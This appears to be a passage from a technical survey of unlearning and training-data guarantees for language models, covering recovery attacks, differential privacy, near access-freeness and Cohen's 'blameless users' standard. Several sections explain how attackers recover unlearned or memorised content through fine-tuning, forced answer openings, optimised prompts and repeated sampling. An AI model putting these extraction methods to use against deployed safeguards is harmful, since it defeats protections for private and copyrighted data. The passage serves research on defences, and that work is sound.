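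Yoon and colleagues suggest that the form of the fine-tuning examples matters more than their subject. They made a model unlearn the names of ten TOFU authors, then fine-tuned it either on other questions about the same authors or on questions that asked for different authors' names and were worded like the forgotten questions. After 50 steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the same authors recovered no names, while fine-tuning on the similarly worded questions quickly recovered some.

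This fits the finding that unlearning had mainly suppressed the standard opening of the answer. Fine-tuning on similar sentences makes that opening likely again, and an attacker who controls the sampler can recover most of the names by typing the opening themselves. In this case, fast recovery under fine-tuning did indicate that a sampling attack would work.

### Knowledge that a sampler may not reach

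That inference can also fail. Suppose a network stores a signal sₖ for each forgotten fact *k*, and one shared weight *g* controls whether any of these signals reach the output. The logit of the right answer is

z = b + g · sₖ

and every wrong answer has a logit of *b*. If unlearning sets *g* to zero, all the answers are tied, whatever text the attacker forces. An attacker can resample or read the whole ranking without learning anything about the right answer. But training on a few of the forgotten facts increases *g*, because that makes their answers more likely. With g = 0.5 and sₖ = 6, each right answer becomes about 20 times as likely as any one wrong answer, including for facts that the attacker never supplied.

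Recovery shows that the weights contain information about the missing fact, so I(K; W | A) in the inequality from the discussion of data filtering is above zero. A sampling attack works only if some of that information reaches the output, so I(K; Y | A) must also be above zero. Fine-tuning can create a route to the output that didn't exist before.

Unlearning in practice probably leaves many ways to recover some of the removed knowledge. Doshi and Stickland found that rewording questions or adding five solved examples could increase accuracy more than tenfold. In *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), a Llama 2 model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books answered 3.6% of questions correctly when asked directly. Optimised input vectors combined with top-k sampling raised this to 38.2%, counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. The original model answered 34.5% correctly with one attempt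 per question. Using those vectors requires more access than control of the sampler, and the result doesn't show how much top-k sampling would have recovered alone.

### When knowledge doesn't return

A failed attempt at recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the attacker may have used poor settings. Deeb and Roger tested a model trained with RepNoise, a defence that makes fine-tuning harder. After a wider search of learning rates, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

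A damaged model can also look resistant to fine-tuning. Ataee and Triantafillou found that a modest amount of retraining restored 27 percentage points of accuracy to a model unlearned with RMU, but very little to models whose general behaviour had collapsed. Those models may have been too badly damaged to use the knowledge, whether or not they still contained it.

The training data may also fail to change the relevant weights. Chen and colleagues explain that the gradient for a weight in a linear layer is proportional to its input activation. If an input is active only on forgotten material, fine-tuning on other text barely changes the weight. An unlearning method can therefore resist such fine-tuning by changing those weights, but the protection weakens once the attacker has some of the forgotten material.

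Retraining on some facts might also fail to recover others if the model hid each fact separately. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a model by making it hide some invented birthdays but not others. Retraining still raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, so separate hiding may be difficult to achieve. A model that did hide facts separately could pass their test and still reveal each fact when an attacker forced its answer to start with the right words.

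## Formal guarantees about training data

Tests of unlearning cover only the attacks that someone has tried, but a few training methods come with mathematical proofs that can cover every possible way of sampling.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a randomised procedure. An old survey technique for asking about embarrassing traits shows the idea. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People with the trait then say "yes" three-quarters of the time, and people without it a quarter of the time. A "yes" is only weak evidence about the person who gave it, but the interviewer can still estimate how common the trait is.

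Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2025), in *Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, give the general definition. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The term δ allows for rare failures. In the survey, e^ε is 3 and δ is 0. For a language model, M is the whole training run, the result is the weights, and the probabilities come from random choices made during training. With ε = 2 and δ = 0, including a record can make any outcome at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

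Developers usually achieve this by changing each training step. They compute a separate gradient gᵢ for every record in a batch of size B, shrink any gradient longer than a limit C, and add random noise to the sum:

g = (1/B) · (Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

No record can then contribute more than C to the sum, and the noise is large enough to obscure a contribution of that size.

### Why no sampler can weaken it

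Let *f* be anything an attacker does with the weights, such as forcing tokens, ranking them or drawing a billion answers. Let A be everything the attacker brings, including any text they type. As Cohen (2026) notes in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, the same limit applies to the attacker's result:

Pr[f(M(D), A) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′), A) ∈ S] + δ

This is the post-processing rule. Let S′ be the set of all weights from which the attacker's method would produce a result in S. The attacker gets a result in S exactly when training produces weights in S′, and the definition already limits the probability of that. If the attacker also uses random numbers, the argument holds for each possible choice of them and therefore for the average.

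Suppose the 30-bit code from the earlier examples appears in a single training record. A model trained without that record has about a 0.09% chance of producing the code at least once in a million draws. With ε = 2 and δ = 0, training on the record can raise this chance to at most 0.7%, whatever sampler the attacker uses. The term I(K; W | A) in the inequality from the discussion of data filtering is then at most 2.9 bits, so the attacker still lacks at least 27 of the code's 30 bits.

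Differential privacy also makes the earlier example, in which greedy decoding printed a nine-digit secret, very unlikely. With the same ε and δ, greedy decoding prints a random nine-digit secret from a single record with probability at most 7.4 in a billion.

Unlike Glukhov and colleagues' limit on leakage, the guarantee doesn't weaken with every query, because it already holds against an attacker who has the complete weights. The total ε rises only if the developer uses the same record again, for instance to train and publish a second model. Fine-tuning is also post-processing, so the guarantee survives tampering.

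Nobody can confirm the guarantee by examining the published weights, because it concerns the probabilities of all the models that training might have produced. Users therefore have to trust that the developer implemented the training correctly.

### Why it doesn't remove a topic

If two datasets differ in *k* records, changing one record at a time multiplies the limit by e^ε at each step. For δ = 0, the group rule is therefore

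Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 2 and 100 related documents, the factor is e²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁸⁶. For any realistic attack, this puts the limit on the probability of success above 1, so the limit is meaningless. For the 30-bit code, the limit on the probability that a single guess is correct reaches 45% when ten records contain the code and exceeds 100% when eleven do.

Differential privacy is designed to let a model learn what many training examples have in common. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe the aim as learning about a population while learning nothing about an individual. A medical study should still find that smoking causes cancer, whether or not a particular smoker takes part. A dangerous laboratory method described in hundreds of papers is more like that finding than like one patient's record. The same is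 true of a skill such as programming, which a model learns from millions of examples.

A developer could protect a topic by treating all the documents about it as one record. By the group rule, 100 documents could have a combined ε of 2 if each had an ε of 0.02, but that would take far more noise. At ε = 0, the weights don't depend on the documents. Data filtering achieves this for every document it removes, without adding noise. Filtering is therefore the better choice for a topic that developers can identify in advance, while differential privacy is more useful when any record might contain a secret.

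### What private training costs

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, the one-billion-parameter model was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) still cited it as evidence that private training works at production scale. Researchers have fine-tuned larger models with differential privacy, but the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data.

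*VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps, each using about 518,000 sequences to average out the noise. The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than whole documents, so the factor for a 5,000-token article that fills five sequences is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Some documents also appear up to seven times in the training data, and each copy counts as a separate record. For a short document that appears seven times, the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

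The report compares VaultGemma with an ordinary model of the same size and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma Team concludes that private training produces models about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Performance on trivia drops sharply, which makes sense because many trivia answers appear in few documents.

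Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and scored their claims with an automated checker, in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. On science topics, an average of 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though the source articles were written after its release and were probably in VaultGemma's training data. VaultGemma made false claims about what it had failed to learn, rather than simply leaving it out. A model with missing knowledge might do the same after a forced opening.

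In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared only once per pass. With enough noise to bring ε to 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. The group rule would have allowed it to learn those, so private training can suppress more than the proof requires. But the experiment was small, and developers can't count on this extra suppression. Google's announcement of VaultGemma (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) explains that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact found in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one found in many.

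The VaultGemma Team also tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples. The model never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, whereas all the ordinary Gemma models they tested sometimes did. This result agrees with the proof, but the test covers only one kind of attack.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a guarantee about outputs. For every copyrighted work C, they compare a model *p* with a safe model trained without access to C, which serves as the reference model. In its strictest form, *k*-near access-freeness requires that for every prompt *x*, work C and output *y*,

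p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x)

Adding up the probabilities of individual outputs gives the same limit for any event, such as producing a close copy of C. If the safe model would produce one once in a trillion attempts, a model with *k* = 10 could do so about once in a billion. The limit doesn't stop a model from repeating a whole work that a user puts in the prompt and asks for back, because the safe model would repeat it too. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting a text into a word processor.

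A network could satisfy this definition even if its weights encoded the entire training set, as long as it didn't output the copyrighted works. That may be acceptable for copyright, where the concern is what the model outputs, but the definition gives little protection against someone who can search the weights by other means.

One of their methods shows the problem. It splits the training data in two so that each work appears in only one half, trains a model on each half, and gives each answer a probability of

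p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose q₁ has memorised a passage and produces it half the time, while q₂ gives it a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The minimum is 10⁻²⁰, so the combined model will almost never produce the passage unless Z(x) is also tiny. But someone who has both networks can sample from q₁ alone and get the passage in two draws on average.

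More recent methods apply the limit one token at a time. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, combine a safe model trained on openly licensed text with a more capable, risky one:

p* ∝ p_safe^w · p_risky^(1−w)

At each token, the sampler chooses the weight *w* that keeps *p** as close as possible to the risky model without exceeding a limit on its divergence from the safe one. Any unused allowance carries over to later tokens. Across six pairs of models, this reduced the gap in copying between the risky and safe models by up to 75%. Pairing Llama 3.1 70B with a small safe model made generation only about 1.1 times slower. But the main version limits the average divergence, so it doesn't guarantee the strict limit above for every output. Anyone with the Llama weights can also run that model without the safe one.

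### How these models can still copy

Near access-freeness can fail even when the attacker has no control of the sampler. Cohen proves this by constructing a model that encodes its training data as a slight bias. When the prompt is the number *j*, the model returns bit *j* of the training data with probability

1/2 + β/2, where β = 2ᵏ − 1

and the opposite bit otherwise. The safe model tosses a fair coin. The correct bit is therefore exactly 2ᵏ times as likely under the model as under the safe model, which the definition allows for any *k* up to 1.

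With *k* = 0.1, the model outputs the correct bit 53.6% of the time. A user who asks for each bit 10,000 times and takes the majority answer has less than a one in a hundred billion chance of getting a given bit wrong. A text of 1,000 characters has about 8,000 bits, so copying it takes 80 million queries. With *k* = 20, a similar model can return 20 correct bits per query, so 400 queries are enough. An attacker who reads the probabilities needs to read them only once per bit, even at *k* = 0.1, because the correct bit is always the more likely one.

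The guarantee fails here because it covers one prompt at a time. Each answer may leak up to *k* bits, and nothing limits the total across answers.

Cohen's other proof concerns the method that splits the training data in two, and it needs only one prompt, which describes the ideas in a work without quoting it. Suppose each model also stores a list of the works in its half, indexed by their ideas. When a user describes a work in the first half, that half's model, q₁, returns the work with certainty. The other model, q₂, gives it a tiny but positive probability. The minimum of the two probabilities is then zero for every other answer, so after rescaling, the combined model returns the work with certainty.

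This is consistent with Vyas and colleagues' theorem about the method, because the theorem's limit depends on how much the two models differ on the prompt. If q₂ gives the work a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰, *k* can be about 1,000 bits under the theorem, which gives no protection.

These models are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. But Cohen also discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on real image models. Repeated sampling raised the rate of infringing images from 0.40% to 13.64% with ordinary captions as prompts, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with optimised prompts. Li and colleagues tested a modified version of Vyas and colleagues' algorithm, so their results are strong but not conclusive evidence against the original.

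### Blameless users

Cohen instead proposes protecting only users who don't cause the copying themselves. He identifies them by imagining the same user in a "clean room", working with a model trained without a certain work or anything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if their chance of producing something substantially similar to the missing work is at most β, whichever work is left out and whatever else the user knows. The same limit applies to protected works that were never in the training data. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of copying a protected work when using the real model.

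Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this standard with

κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ

Here N is the number of protected works the training data draws on. The proof requires that at most one training item contain or derive from each work, which avoids the group rule. With ε = 2, δ = 0 and 10,000 works, a user who wants at most a 1% risk of copying needs a clean-room risk of about one in 7 million. Cohen conjectures that a careful user could achieve a risk between one in a million and one in a billion, but nobody, including the user, can check this. Cohen also considers it hopeless to remove enough duplication from the data used to train a large model from scratch, though it may be feasible for tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples.

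The definition gives no guarantee for users who would copy in the clean room, where the model has no knowledge of the work, because a malicious user can always produce a copy without the model's help. Whether the guarantee applies depends on what the user could produce in the clean room, not on their intent. Someone who has never seen a document and tries to extract it with generic requests would almost certainly fail there, so they count as blameless and the guarantee limits their success.

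But suppose an attacker has the first half of a document and forces it into the model's answer. Their clean-room output would already resemble the document, so they don't count as blameless. The definition therefore doesn't limit their chance of getting the second half from the real model, even though that is the new text a developer would want to keep from them.

Differential privacy still applies when an attacker supplies the first half of a training document and the model completes it. The first half is part of A, and if the document is a single record, the probability that the model supplies the second half is at most e^ε times the probability for a model trained without the document, plus δ. A developer concerned about deliberate attackers should therefore rely on this bound directly.

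### Guarantees on weights and on outputs

A guarantee that limits what a model's weights can reveal about its training data holds for every sampler, because the sampled text is a function of the weights and whatever the attacker supplies. If a guarantee limits only the text produced by a particular sampling procedure, it no longer applies once the attacker uses a different procedure.

| Guarantee | What it limits | Holds for every sampler | Main gap |
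|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Influence of removed documents on the weights | yes | Missed documents, and facts that other text implies |
| Differential privacy | Influence of one record on the weights | yes | Facts found in many records |
| Near access-freeness | Output for one prompt | no | Repeated prompts, direct use of the weights |
| Anchored decoding | Output of one sampler | no | Running the risky model alone |
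| Glukhov and colleagues' leakage limit | Replies from one service | no | Running the model without the limit |

A guarantee could also limit every probability the network can compute. A proof that right and wrong answers stay tied after any text, as in the earlier shared-weight example, would hold for every sampler, though not after fine-tuning. But for a real network, the proof would have to cover every text an attacker might force, and the results Großmann collects show that such proofs are computationally intractable in the worst case. Data filtering and differential privacy avoid this difficulty because their guarantees come from how the developer trained the model, so nobody has to check the finished network on every possible text.
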